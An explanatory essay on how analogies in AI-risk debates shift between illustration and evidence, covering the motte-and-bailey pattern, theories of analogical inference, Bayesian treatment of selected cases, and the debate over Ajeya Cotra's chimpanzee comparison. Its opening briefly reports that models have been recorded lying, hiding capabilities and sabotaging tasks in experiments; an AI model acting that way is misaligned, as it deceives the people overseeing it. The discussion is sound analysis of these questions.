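# Analogies about AI risk that shift between illustration and evidence

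## Two ways to read an analogy, and the motte-and-bailey pattern

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) rely heavily on comparisons. Some worried writers liken advanced AI to a chimpanzee raised in a family home, or the training of an AI system to human evolution. Sceptics have likened chatbots to parrots and AI as a whole to electricity. Much of the disagreement is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the aims that its developers or users intend. A misaligned system pursues something else, perhaps very competently. Researchers have already recorded models lying, hiding capabilities and sabotaging tasks, though many of the most worrying cases come from staged experiments, according to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from a Washington think tank. It is harder to observe in advance what far more capable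 systems would do, so both sides compare them to things that people have seen. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* notes frequent confusion about how people use these comparisons and how to judge them.

Suppose a speaker at a public meeting says that releasing a powerful AI system would be like releasing cane toads in Australia. Scientists brought the toads to Queensland in 1935 to eat the beetles that were ruining the sugar cane. The toads did little to control the beetles and spread across the north of the country. "So we know what will happen," the speaker says. An engineer in the audience objects that toads breed in ponds, whereas a company runs its model on its own machines and can turn them off. "Of course AI isn't a toad," the speaker answers. "I was only illustrating how a helpful thing can get out of control." The engineer sits down, but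 half an hour later, when someone asks why the town should oppose a new data centre, the speaker gives the cane toads as the reason.

### Source, target and disanalogy

Philosophers call the toads the source, the familiar thing the comparison starts from, and AI the target, the thing it is meant to tell us about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the standard form of an argument by analogy. The premises are that the source and target are alike in certain known respects and that the source has some further feature. The conclusion is that the target has that feature too, or one like it. The premises can be true and the conclusion false, so the argument can support its conclusion to some degree but can't make it certain.

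The source and target of an analogy always differ somewhere. John Maynard Keynes called the known differences the negative analogy. *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (2026), which follows the philosopher of science Mary Hesse, also counts cases where both things have a property but in different ways. Most of these differences don't affect the argument. For example, toads are brown and AI models are not, but colour had no effect on how the toads spread. Here, a disanalogy means a difference that bears on the conclusion. The engineer found a possible one. The toads spread by breeding, so it matters a good deal whether an AI system can copy itself beyond its owner's reach.

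### Three readings of one comparison

On the illustrative reading, a comparison makes a claim easier to grasp but gives no reason to believe it. For example, gradient descent, the procedure used to train most current AI systems, repeatedly adjusts a model's internal numbers in whatever direction slightly reduces its errors. *What Is AI*, a university outreach page, compares this to walking down a mountain in thick fog. Height stands for how wrong the model is, and the walker, who can feel only the slope underfoot, keeps stepping downhill. The comparison helps explain training but would be a poor basis for predictions about it. A walker has only two dimensions to move in, while a large model has billions, and a spot that is a hollow along some of them often slopes down along others. A reader who relied on the comparison might wrongly infer that training must get stuck in the first hollow.

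On the possibility reading, the toads show that something can happen, not how likely it is. One case is enough to refute a general claim. If a developer says that nobody loses control of a thing they introduced on purpose, the toads are a counterexample. The engineer's remark about ponds is irrelevant, because the developer's claim made no exception for animals that breed. The toads have no bearing on the narrower claim that nobody loses control of software.

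On the evidential reading, the speaker offers the toads as a reason to think a bad outcome with AI is more likely. "So we know how this goes" makes sense only on this reading. The engineer's objection now matters, and so does the record of other species introductions, including those that went well. The remaining support for the conclusion can then be calculated.

An analogy can be evidence even if it gives only weak support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes engineers who predict the stresses in a planned structure by running water through a system of pipes, which works because the equations for the two problems share a mathematical form. At the weak extreme, it cites Thomas Reid, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, who listed what the other planets have in common with Earth and concluded only that it was "not unreasonable to think" them inhabited. Darwin wrote in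 an 1860 letter that the analogy with domestic breeding made natural selection probable "in some very slight degree", and he thought that was enough to justify testing the idea against a large body of facts. So a speaker who falls back from "we know how this goes" to "this is some reason to worry" has weakened the claim but is still offering evidence, and still has to answer objections to the analogy.

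The word "plausible", which people use constantly in these debates, is also ambiguous. It can mean that a claim has a certain probability, or that it has passed a first screening and deserves investigation. The second sense is stronger than bare possibility but doesn't assign a probability. Someone who says that the toads make an AI disaster plausible could mean either, and the audience will probably not ask which.

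### Waller's classification

Argumentation theorists have long disagreed about whether an analogy can be a reason at all. *Beardsley's Theory of Analogy* (Barker, 1989) quotes Monroe Beardsley as holding that analogies illustrate and lead to hypotheses, but that using one as a reason for a principle is a fallacy. If he was right, the evidential reading is always a mistake, which is hard to reconcile with how research works. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann was testing compounds against spasms and saw that one of them, meperidine, made mice curl their tails into an S, an effect previously observed only with morphine. The two drugs also had similar chemical structures. Schaumann guessed that meperidine might dull pain as well, and tests on animals and then on people confirmed that it did. The similarities made his guess reasonable even before the tests.

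Bruce Waller's *Classifying and Analyzing Analogies* (2001) draws a more useful distinction, between kinds of analogy with different functions. Figurative analogies explain a point without arguing for it. His example is Samuel Johnson's remark that testimony is like an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the strength of the archer, while an argument is like an arrow from a crossbow, which flies as hard when a child shoots it. This comparison would not persuade someone who doubts that arguments stand on their own merits. Waller does not consider this a defect, because Johnson only needed to explain the distinction.

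The other two kinds in his scheme are arguments. An inductive analogy uses known similarities to infer that another is probable. For example, if Alice and Barbara like the same films, food and poems, Barbara will probably like a novelist Alice likes. If she doesn't, that is merely surprising, not inconsistent. A deductive analogy applies the same principle to two cases. In her defence of abortion, Judith Jarvis Thomson imagines that you wake to find yourself connected to a sick violinist who needs your kidneys for nine months. If you think you may disconnect yourself, you must be relying on some principle, and Thomson argues that it also permits a woman pregnant through rape to have an abortion. Someone who accepts the principle but rejects the conclusion is inconsistent.

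Both kinds turn up in debates about AI. *Analogy Bank for AI Safety* gives a specimen of reasoning from case to case: AI might do more harm than good, as cigarettes do, and governments regulate cigarettes, so they should regulate AI. This concerns what people ought to do, and the natural way to test it is to ask which principle justifies the rules on tobacco and whether AI falls under it. A comparison that is meant to predict how AI will behave is inductive in Waller's sense, and corresponds to the evidential reading. (His terms are not universal. *When Figurative Analogies Fail* (2010) uses "figurative analogies" for arguments that connect entirely different spheres of reality, so two theorists can agree about a case and label it in opposite ways.)

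Waller concedes that nothing in an analogy itself marks it as an illustration or an argument, so a listener has to look at the whole context and ask what the analogy is meant to accomplish. Some analogies can serve both functions. He quotes the leader of a team of Italian marble cutters, who was asked whether the artist is the person who supplies the model or the craftsmen who carve it. The quarryman replied that the artist is like the composer of a symphony, who does not try to play all the parts. Waller thinks this works best as an illustration. But the same words could easily serve as an argument that if you agree a composer need not perform the music, you should accept by the same principle that a sculptor need not hold the chisel.

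Some illustrative analogies can't be converted into arguments, even when someone wants to use them that way. Waller gives an example. Writers explaining Freud have compared neurotic behaviour to a steam engine's safety valve, which does no useful work but keeps the boiler from exploding. The comparison works as an illustration of Freud's theory, but someone who argued that people need neuroses because engines need safety valves would be misusing it, since no principle connects the two cases.

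### Shackel's castle

The speaker at the meeting exploited this double use, knowingly or not. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, Nicholas Shackel (2005) named the general manoeuvre after the motte-and-bailey, a type of medieval castle. The motte was a stone tower on a mound, easy to defend but dark and dank. The bailey was the pleasant land around it, protected only by a ditch. People lived off the bailey, withdrew to the motte when a serious attack came, and returned once the attackers had given up. In an argument, the bailey is the bold claim that someone really wants to make, and the motte is the modest claim they retreat to when challenged.

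The philosopher Shackel used the motte-and-bailey image to criticize postmodernist writers. One of his examples is Michel Foucault's claim that truth "is already power", which sounds like a startling discovery about truth itself. Foucault also wrote that readers should understand "truth" as a system of ordered procedures for producing and circulating statements. When Shackel substitutes this definition for "truth" in the startling passages, they become mundane remarks about institutions. He argues that such authors retreat to the mundane version when critics press them and return to the startling one afterwards. He calls this "systematic vacillation".

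In 2014, after other writers had begun applying the idea to politics, ethics and religion, Shackel corrected a common misunderstanding of it. He explained that a motte and bailey is, strictly speaking, a doctrine (a body of propositions) and not a fallacy (a bad argument). People can use such a doctrine to argue badly, most crudely by presenting the case for the motte as if it were a case for the bailey. The doctrine doesn't have to involve equivocation, the use of one word in two senses. Foucault's "truth" does involve it, but a person can also assert the bold propositions on one occasion and the modest ones on another without changing the meaning of any term.

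Third, some people had defended a movement by saying that different members held the motte and the bailey, so no single person had reasoned badly. Shackel agreed that this would be a good defence against a charge of fallacy, which has to be about a single argument, but it does not protect a doctrine from criticism. A critic may fairly object when people profess the same doctrine and some of them advance the bailey under cover of others who defend the motte.

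Most people who use the phrase know it from blogs, chiefly Slate Star Codex, written by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. In *All In All, Another Brick In The Motte*, Alexander (2014) counts helping to popularise the concept among the better things the blog had done. One of his examples comes from the older debate about AI. When asked to defend their certainty, some believers in a coming "singularity" define it as a time when technology has become unimaginably different, which hardly anyone would rule out. The rest of the time they mean an intelligence explosion, a far more specific scenario that needs a lot more evidence. Alexander's version differs slightly from Shackel's. Unlike Shackel, he calls the pattern a fallacy, and he describes one arguer who makes a bold statement, retreats to a modest one, insists the modest one was the meaning all along, and goes back to the bold one when the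 argument is over.

*A Motte and Bailey Ambiguity* (2016), a philosophical blog post, points out that nearly every position has a well-defended core with guesses and suggestions around it. That is how people explore a subject. Someone who gives up the outer claims under criticism and keeps the core has done nothing wrong, and neither has someone who returns to the outer claims with a proper defence of them. The flaw lies in how people handle a position during an argument, and it shows only when they move repeatedly between the core and the outer claims. Whether an accusation is fair therefore depends heavily on whether they have done so.

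### The same words in a weaker role

The cane toad analogy fits the motte-and-bailey pattern well, with the evidential reading as the bailey and the illustrative reading as the motte. A role shift is using an analogy in one role to persuade and in a weaker role when somebody challenges it. The possibility reading can also serve as the motte, because "I only meant that it could happen" is about as easy to defend as "I was only illustrating" and sounds more substantial.

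Role shifts are harder to notice than Shackel's original cases. With Foucault, a reader can catch the moment when a word changes its meaning, and can test the suspicion by crossing the word out. The speaker at the meeting gave "toad" and "AI" the same meaning throughout. Only the use of the comparison changed, first as a reason and then as an illustration, and nothing in the sentence shows which use it has. A commenter on *Mottes and Baileys in AI Discourse*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes that people would find the shift harder to make if they had to write their arguments out, because writing fixes the central claim. That seems right for claims, but it would help less with an analogy, since the written sentence reads the same before and after the shift. A reader would have to look at the context, such as a "so" that introduces a conclusion or whatever other reasons the speaker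 gives.

Shackel's point about different people also applies to analogies. *Mottes and Baileys in AI Discourse* discusses the arguments around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It criticizes claims and policies more than comparisons. The essay credits the institute's people with phrasing things carefully at their best and with openly stating their bolder beliefs, but it also describes a wider group of worried people who usually aren't careful. Something similar can easily happen with an analogy when an author publishes it with a caveat and others repeat it without one. A critic can then object to how a whole camp uses the comparison, but that doesn't show that the author ever used it as evidence.

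### The critic's matching error

Critics make a misdirected refutation when they defeat one reading of an analogy and present this as defeating another. Suppose a different speaker argues from laboratory tests that a certain model tries to copy itself to other machines, and mentions the toads at the end as an illustration. The engineer replies that toads breed in ponds and declares the worry baseless. That would be a fair reply to an argument from toads, but it doesn't address the laboratory tests.

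Another example is a developer who says that nobody loses control of a thing they introduced on purpose. Told about the toads, the developer answers that most introduced species do little damage. This may well be true, and it would matter a lot if the question were how likely trouble is, but the developer said it never happens, and the toads are a counterexample. The opposite error is also possible. The engineers' system of pipes would be a poor way to explain twisting forces to a beginner, so it fails as an illustration, but that doesn't make the stresses it predicts any less accurate.

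Waller claims that textbooks mistakenly judge one type of analogy by the standards of another, and he warns that this makes legitimate analogies look fundamentally flawed. One textbook he names discusses only figurative analogies and then grades them as arguments, which they are not.

*All In All, Another Brick In The Motte* describes a related tactic, "weak-manning", which means attacking a foolish position that some real people hold instead of the better one the opponent holds. Alexander, crediting a friend, calls this the mirror image of the motte and bailey, because one swaps in a weaker position to make attack easier and the other a stronger position to make defence easier. The two sides can end up deadlocked, with one accused of weak-manning and the other of using a motte and bailey. A misdirected refutation needs even less material than a weak man, because the critic doesn't have to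 find a foolish ally of the opponent and can use a single sentence by one author that can be read in two ways.

A critic who accuses an opponent of motte and bailey may be avoiding the argument. The rhetorician Randy Harris made this objection in *Commentary on Shackel* (2003), his conference reply to an early version of Shackel's ideas. Harris extended the metaphor, saying that such a critic has retreated to a siege engine when the discussion should be taking place on the bailey.

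## How much an analogy can prove

When the speaker at the public meeting gives the cane toads as a reason to oppose a data centre, the analogy serves as evidence, and the audience can ask how strong it is. The answer depends on more than the number of resemblances. John Stuart Mill thought that every resemblance adds some probability to the conclusion unless people know it to be irrelevant, which would mean one could judge an analogy largely by counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. "Has the same colour as", applied to swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", applied to lines. For example, if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but nobody should expect lines of equal length to do so, because nothing connects the shared rules with flocking.

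### Connections that carry over

Mary Hesse put such connections at the centre of her 1966 account of analogy. Her simplest example, which Bartha (2015) reproduces in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, is a table for someone wondering whether there are humans on the Moon. It has one column for Earth and one for the Moon. Both are spherical, but only Earth has an atmosphere. Earth has humans, and the Moon's entry is a question mark. Hesse distinguished the similarities and differences between the columns from the connections, usually causal, within each column. The shared shape gives little reason to expect humans on the Moon, since being round doesn't give a planet people, but the lack of air is a strong reason to doubt it, because people need air.

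Hesse set three requirements for a scientific analogy. The source and target must share observable properties, those properties must be causally related to the feature being inferred, and the target must not be known to lack anything essential to that causal relation. For example, physicists developed the theory of heat conduction by analogy with a flowing fluid. Hesse held that the analogy became unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to how fluids flow.

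The causal requirement seems too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve things that lightning had in common with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its power to melt metals. Pointed metal attracted the fluid, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and attraction to points, but they went together reliably in the laboratory, which was reason enough to test his guess by experiment.

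Paul Bartha's account allows for Franklin's analogy. Bartha (2020) restates its two conditions in *Norton's material theory of analogy*. The source must have a clear connection between the known similarities and the feature to be carried over, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the same connection could hold in the target. To apply these conditions, a critic lists the features the connection depends on, then checks that the target has at least one of them and isn't known to lack any.

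Thomas Reid's argument for life on other planets shows how the test works. Easwaran explains, in a review of Bartha's book *By Parallel Reasoning*, that life on Earth depends on an atmosphere and liquid water, so the analogy with Mars weakened greatly when astronomers found that Mars lacked them. The analogy recovered somewhat when later research showed that Mars had both several billion years ago. By the same test, the high hopes people had for both cane toads and AI are irrelevant, and someone who argues from the toads to AI has to say what made the toads spread and what corresponds to it in an AI system.

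### Norton's covering fact

Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any checklist can separate good analogies from bad ones. The Moon's dark depressions look like seas but hold no water. Sound and water waves travel through a medium, so physicists inferred that light must too, an idea that lost support after Einstein introduced relativity. Both analogies had a causal connection in the source, but their conclusions were still false. Norton argues that an analogical inference is good because of a particular fact about the world, "some fact that embraces both systems".

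Norton's main example is Galileo, who saw points of light appear on the dark part of the Moon, grow, and join the advancing sunlit edge. Mountain tops on Earth catch the sun before the plains do, so Galileo inferred that the Moon had mountains, and he used simple geometry to estimate that the tallest was four miles high. The inference works because straight rays of sunlight form shadows in the same way on both bodies. Given this fact, the Earth is only a convenient example. Norton remarks that Galileo could equally have thought of a person's head turning in a lantern-lit room, where the tip of the nose lights up first.

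A general fact that covers both cane toads and AI might be that anything that copies itself faster than people can remove it will spread. If that is true and AI systems meet the condition, the conclusion follows without the analogy. Other similarities between toads and AI won't help if AI systems don't meet the condition.

Bartha accepts that this analysis suits Galileo but thinks it fails for many respectable analogies, where researchers are still hoping to find the covering fact. Around 1870 some physicists suggested that hydrogen gives off light at a few sharp frequencies for the same sort of reason that a violin string produces distinct notes. They had no independent evidence for this, so they looked for simple whole-number ratios between the frequencies. The ratios they found involved 20, 27 and 32, which was far from simple, and the idea eventually failed. Bartha thinks it was a reasonable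 conjecture until then.

Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, agrees with almost everything in Bartha's paper but disagrees on this point. The spectral lines come from quantum jumps, so the supposed common fact was false, and Norton thinks the inference was a fallacy from the start. He is asking what justifies an inference, while Bartha wants to help people who don't yet know how things will turn out. People arguing about future AI are in that position, so Bartha's test is more useful to them, but passing it only makes a conclusion worth investigating and doesn't justify it.

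### One case, and how somebody chose it

Even a relevant source may be a single case, and probability theory gives a way to work out how far one case should move anyone. Bayes' rule is simplest when stated in odds:

odds after the observation = odds before it × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable an observation is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone claims 70% of minds raised in a certain way turn dangerous, and the only rival claim is that 30% do. A listener first gives the 70% claim a probability of 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4. The listener then learns that one such mind, drawn at random, turned dangerous. That had a 70% chance of happening on the first claim and 30% on the rival, so the likelihood ratio is 7/3. Multiplying 1/4 by 7/3 gives odds of 7 to 12, or a probability of about 37%.

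The listener's estimate that the next mind raised this way will turn dangerous rises modestly, from 38% to about 45%.

Suppose instead that the speaker looked through twenty cases for a dangerous one and reported it. The chance that twenty independent cases include at least one is over 99.9% if 30% of minds turn dangerous, and higher still if 70% do. The speaker was almost certain to find an example either way, so the likelihood ratio is very close to 1 and the listener should stay at 20%, even if the story is the same in every detail.

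*Selection Biases in Likelihood Arguments* (Kotzen, 2012) discusses a well-known illustration of selection bias from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Someone pulls a large fish from a pond and takes it as evidence that most of the fish there are large. Then they notice that the holes in the net are too big to hold a small fish. The net would have brought up a large fish whatever the pond was like, so the catch is no evidence about the rest of the fish.

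Philosophers disagree about how to put such facts into the calculation. Kotzen points out that we can't add everything we know about how the observation came about, because that includes the fact that the net brought up a large fish. The catch would then be certain on either hypothesis, and by the same reasoning nothing would ever be evidence for anything. Kotzen also considers a prisoner who survives a firing squad. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, yet surviving still seems a good reason to think that the shooters missed on purpose. In practice, an analogy usually raises an easier question, which is whether the speaker would have had a similar story to tell even if the claim were false.

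The remedy is to look at the reference class, the full set of comparable cases, because a speaker could take the same frightening example from a mostly dangerous set or a mostly safe one. If seven of ten randomly drawn cases are dangerous, the listener's 20% rises to about 88%, and if only three are, it falls below 1%.

Writers can select analogies without being dishonest. People remember dramatic cases, so a writer who compares AI to a chimpanzee rather than a dog may have thought of the chimpanzee first. Writers also select which similarities to mention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the presentation of an analogical argument "always partisan", because advocates play up the similarities and critics play up the differences.

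### From the source to the target

So far the calculation has been about minds raised in a certain way, and an AI system may not belong with them. Let s be the probability that the source and target share the mechanism that produced the result. Let p1 be the probability of the conclusion if they share it, and p0 the probability if they don't. Then the overall probability is

P = s·p1 + (1 − s)·p0

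Suppose p1 is 0.9 and p0 is 0.2. If s is 0.1, P is 0.09 + 0.18, or 27%. If s is 0.6, P is 0.54 + 0.08, or 62%. The listener's view of the source is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from s, the probability that the AI system works in the same way.

A good disanalogy lowers s. Suppose a listener starts with s at 0.6, and an engineer shows that the mechanism almost certainly needs something that AI systems lack. If s falls to 0.1, the probability drops from 62% to 27%, and the analogy loses most of its force as evidence. But even if s fell to zero, the probability would still be 20%, because p0 rests on any other reasons for expecting trouble, so refuting the analogy doesn't show that AI is safe.

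The same disanalogy does not weaken a case that uses the analogy only as an illustration, because that case rests on something else, such as laboratory tests, and does not depend on s.

Medical researchers routinely gather evidence that can raise the probability that two systems share the relevant structure. In *Confirmation Based on Analogical Inference*, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Gebharter (2019) use the example of an antiviral drug that physicians test on rats before humans. Their model builds on one that Dardashti and three colleagues developed in *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments* (2016) to ask whether laboratory systems can provide evidence about black holes. If the rats recover, a hypothesis about rat immune systems becomes more probable. That makes it more probable that rats and humans share the relevant structure, which in turn makes success in humans more probable. This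 inference requires that the shared structure be neither certain nor ruled out, and that it make both the rat hypothesis and the human one more likely. Recovery must also be more likely if the rat hypothesis is true than if it is false.

*Prospects for Analogue Confirmation* uses coins to show how much this model assumes. Someone tosses a coin. If it lands heads, they put a coin biased towards heads into each of two boxes, and if it lands tails, they put a coin biased towards tails into each. They then take one box out of the room and toss the coin from the other. If it lands heads, that is evidence that the missing coin favours heads too, but only because a single toss decided what went into both boxes. If two strangers had filled the boxes independently, the result would provide no evidence about the missing coin. So the model is correct, but it assumes a link between source and target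 that somebody has to establish by other means.

Sometimes researchers can build that link. The same paper describes work on spinal muscular atrophy, a disease in which motor neurons gradually die. Mice never develop it naturally. They have a single version of the gene involved, while humans also carry an imperfect backup, and mice with two faulty copies die as embryos. Researchers therefore deleted one copy and altered the other to resemble the human backup. The altered mice survive and develop the disease, and this work has helped develop treatments for people. The researchers in effect removed a disanalogy between mice and humans. Someone who argues from a historical episode can't alter the episode in this way, so they have to find independent reasons for a high s.

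Gebharter reports in *The Formal Structure(s) of Analogical Inference* that, in the model from the black hole work, believing two systems to be more alike can sometimes make new evidence from one count for less about the other. This makes sense because someone who is already almost sure that two systems share a mechanism has little left to learn about whether they do.

### What a single instance refutes

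One real case is enough to prove an analogy's claim if the claim is only that something is possible. Under the hypothesis that it never happens, the probability of observing a case is zero, so by Bayes' rule a single case rules out that hypothesis, however confident someone was in it before. It doesn't matter whether the case was picked selectively, because no search can find an instance of something that never occurs.

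The same case is nearly useless for telling whether something happens rarely or usually. If only 1% of cases turned out badly, people who searched 500 of them would still have a greater than 99% chance of finding a bad one. Biologists' discovery of life in Antarctic ice and rocks refuted the idea that such cold rules life out, which removed one objection to Reid's analogy, but it did not show how many frozen planets have life.

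### Changing a mind by making an argument clear

People sometimes change their minds after a good illustration, and are sometimes right to, even though these calculations seem to leave illustrations with no proper influence on belief. Suppose a security officer knows that a computer worm doubles the number of machines it infects every hour, and plans to act when it has reached half the network. A colleague describes an imaginary pond in which the lilies double in area every day, covering half the surface on day twenty-nine and all of it on day thirty. The officer realizes that the plan leaves one hour to respond, and becomes much more worried despite having learned nothing new about worms.

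Standard Bayesian theory handles this badly. It describes an ideal reasoner who already sees everything that follows from their beliefs, and who would have nothing to learn from the pond. Easwaran counts this assumption, known as logical omniscience, among the four main problems for the theory. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen also argues that anyone who follows a rule for raising their confidence without new evidence can be led into bets that are certain to lose money. Some Bayesians reply that people may revise their starting probabilities without following any rule, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a "dark corner of the tent". However theorists settle this, it would be absurd to call the officer irrational, since a student who follows a proof for the first time also changes their mind without making any new observation.

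The objection is right that an illustration can properly change someone's mind, but that doesn't make the illustration evidence. The officer's reason is the arithmetic of doubling, and the lilies only made it easier to see. A simple test is to ask whether the argument would still hold if the analogy's source were invented. The pond was invented, and the argument still holds. But if the story of the cane toads turned out to be a myth, anyone who had relied on it as evidence would have to reconsider.

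An analogy can also raise a possibility that the listener had never considered. The philosopher Wesley Salmon thought that analogies are one of the most important ways to show that a hypothesis is serious enough to deserve a starting probability. An analogy used this way does more than clarify a familiar claim, but it doesn't establish what that probability should be.

Understanding an argument is not evidence that its premises are true. The pond analogy shows what follows if the worm doubles every hour, but the officer still needs network logs to know whether it does. If the officer leaves the conversation more confident that the worm is doubling, the analogy has raised that confidence without providing evidence. The colleague could test for this by asking the officer to explain the worry again without mentioning the pond.

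## The chimpanzee and the lion cub

In late March 2023 Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI system to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee. Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation that funds AI safety research. She made the comparison in an interview with Rob Wiblin on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to work on major world problems. The interview ran for more than two and a half hours and the comparison fills only two short paragraphs of the transcript, but it became a leading example in an argument about whether people worried about AI should use such comparisons at all.

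### What Wiblin asked for

Early in the interview, Wiblin said that other people's views about AI sometimes struck him as completely bananas, and he guessed that they had different analogies in their heads. Cotra answered that no analogy is perfect and that people would need careful experiments, or perhaps mathematics, to clear up such confusions. More than an hour later, Wiblin returned to the "mental pictures that people use in order to reason" about AI. He offered several, including trying to predict the octopus when only its ancestor, the sea snail, exists, and a fleet of aliens who have announced that they are coming but not what they want. He then asked whether any other "mental models or analogies" were worth highlighting.

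He did not say whether he wanted a picture that only helps someone keep an idea in mind or one that people can reason with, which has to be right in the respects that matter. Cotra's reply fits both uses. She credited the comparison to an art podcast. The young animal is cute and its keepers try to steer it, but it is fundamentally alien to them, and however well they raise it, it "could just tear off your face" as an adult. She then recalled stories of primatologists who took baby chimpanzees into their homes. In her telling, the neighbours loved the chimpanzee and it went along to grocery stores, until one day something frightened it and it killed the person who had been like its parent.

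"Could" expresses possibility. The stories support slightly more than that, because they are reports about real animals and Cotra said there were several. But she didn't name an animal or a keeper, or say how many home-raised chimpanzees never hurt anyone, so nobody could base an estimate on the stories.

Wiblin next described how he thought people who aren't worried about AI see it. He began with a can opener and a toaster, admitted that this was a bit silly, and settled on a tool that people have designed. Cotra offered Google Maps as an example, but rejected the comparison. She explained that programmers decided what Google Maps should do and wrote code to do it, whereas AI systems come out of a black-box search that encourages them to be creative and to act as agents. She said that producing them feels "much more like breeding or raising".

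People test an analogy this way when they are treating it as evidence. How Google Maps was made wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted a vivid picture. It matters because people infer from tools they designed that AI will stay under control too, and Cotra's objection weakens that inference considerably. Neither speaker then asked how an AI system differs from a chimpanzee, though they had examined another analogy this way earlier in the interview. That analogy compared humanity to an eight-year-old heir who must choose an adult to run a trillion-dollar company. When Wiblin asked for important disanalogies, Cotra said that the heir picks a finished adult from a pool, while training changes a single model a little at a time, so developers might be able to steer it.

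### Why not a golden retriever?

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Barnett (2024) quotes Cotra's first paragraph, but not the stories of home-raised chimpanzees, and asks why she chose a chimpanzee when a golden retriever "would have been equally valid". He thinks the chimpanzee works well if she wanted to show that misalignment is logically possible. If she wanted to show that it is plausible, or to supply a mental model of AI, he sees no strong reason to prefer the chimpanzee. He does not count it as a reason that the chimpanzee evokes a frightening image and the retriever a pleasant one. He raises the same objection to comparisons with human evolution.

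More broadly, Barnett complains that people constantly mistake analogies for arguments, and that speakers often intend them as arguments. He lists ten examples, from Norbert Wiener's sorcerer's apprentice to Geoffrey Hinton's nuclear weapons, and says that they establish almost nothing important about real AI systems while giving the impression of a model. He also sees a double standard. He agrees with Cotra that Google Maps is a bad analogy, but asks why people worried about AI don't examine their own comparisons as strictly. He wants them to argue directly about how AI systems work and rely much less on analogies, rather than switch to comparing AI to dogs.

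A footnote lists three purposes that an analogy can serve:

1. explaining a new concept to someone;
2. illustrating something, or evoking a picture of it;
3. supplying one case from a reference class, so that people can estimate a base rate or build a model.

He thinks analogies that serve the first two purposes are generally bad arguments, even when they explain well. He considers analogies that serve the third purpose weak until someone makes them rigorous by searching for all the relevant examples, including those that evoke the wrong image. The first two purposes correspond to the illustrative reading and the third to the evidential one. His list omits the possibility reading, which he grants to Cotra in the body of the post. The first version, *Against most AI risk analogies*, credited analogies only with helping to explain a concept to people for the first time. He later added "but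 not all" to the title and included illustrating mental pictures among the things analogies do well.

He concedes quite little to Cotra, because hardly anyone thinks misalignment is logically impossible, and the chimpanzee analogy isn't needed to show that it's possible. An analogy can also show much more than logical possibility and still fall well short of a model of AI. If "plausible" means worth investigating, the chimpanzee analogy may be enough to show that misalignment is plausible. It suggests checking whether good behaviour under supervision reflects good motives, which researchers can test.

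Whether the retriever was an equally good choice depends on what made the chimpanzee dangerous. Its keepers controlled its upbringing but not its ancestry, which was the source of its impulses. Dog breeders shaped the dogs' ancestry over a very long time. Cotra's phrase "breeding or raising" covers both ancestry and upbringing. If training is like breeding, the dog is the closer match, since developers select for behaviour they like and nobody bred chimpanzees for life in a house. If training is like raising, the analogy only works if something in an AI system corresponds to ancestry. Cotra explained elsewhere in the interview that developers first train a model to predict text and then adjust it using human judgements, so perhaps the first stage fills that role. But finding out whether that stage leaves a model with motives that later training can't remove requires evidence about neural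 networks rather than about animals.

Counting species does not help either. People have domesticated only a tiny share of them, so the chimpanzee is the more typical animal, but this matters only if an AI system resembles a species drawn at random from nature.

Barnett guesses that Cotra avoided the retriever because it would have undermined her thesis. In the transcript, Wiblin asks for more examples and Cotra passes on one she had heard, which is a more innocent explanation. That addresses the suspicion about her motives, but the objection remains because an example chosen for being menacing is weak evidence regardless of who chose it.

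He also thinks that such comparisons frequently plant "a detailed-yet-false picture" in people's minds, whatever the speaker intends. The post doesn't test this, but the 80,000 Hours interview contains a small example. Wiblin took the chimpanzee to be a different mind that "thinks differently and draws different conclusions". Cotra later said she expected AI systems to divide the world into objects mostly as people do, and that a chimpanzee or lion cub probably understands objects much as humans do. She said that its impulses and motivations are what differ from ours. So her comparison had at first conveyed something about alien thinking that she didn't believe. She had time to correct it, but someone who sees the comparison only as a quotation won't see the correction.

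### The replies

Chris Leong gave the fullest defence of Cotra in the comments on Barnett's post. He thought the podcast had handled the chimpanzee analogy well because Wiblin had brought up a rival model, AI as a tool, and he argued that people should guard against bias by discussing several models. Barnett replied that the rival was a weak man because, in his view, most intelligent optimists, such as Nora Belrose, Quintin Pope and Robin Hanson, don't think of AI as something like Google Maps. Leong answered that lots of people do think of AI as a tool.

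Both seem right. The tool view exists and deserved an answer, but rejecting it shows only that the chimpanzee comparison is better than a poor alternative. The speakers did look more closely at one other comparison, the economy, which Cotra suggested as another human creation that nobody fully understands. Wiblin asked why anyone should fear AI if they don't fear the economy. They decided that people understand the economy better and that it has changed more slowly. Leong agreed that it would have been nice to discuss a golden retriever or a child as well.

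Leong's second reply uses the chimpanzee more specifically, to warn that appearances can deceive and to raise the question of nature and nurture. Many people compare AI systems to children and assume that kind treatment and good parenting will make them moral. This is probably the best use of the chimpanzee in the exchange, because one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that any mind will turn out well if people raise it well. Barnett accepted that a well-raised mind could turn out badly, but asked what evidence there is that reasonably good training won't produce aligned systems. He considered the question open and didn't think the chimpanzee helped to answer it.

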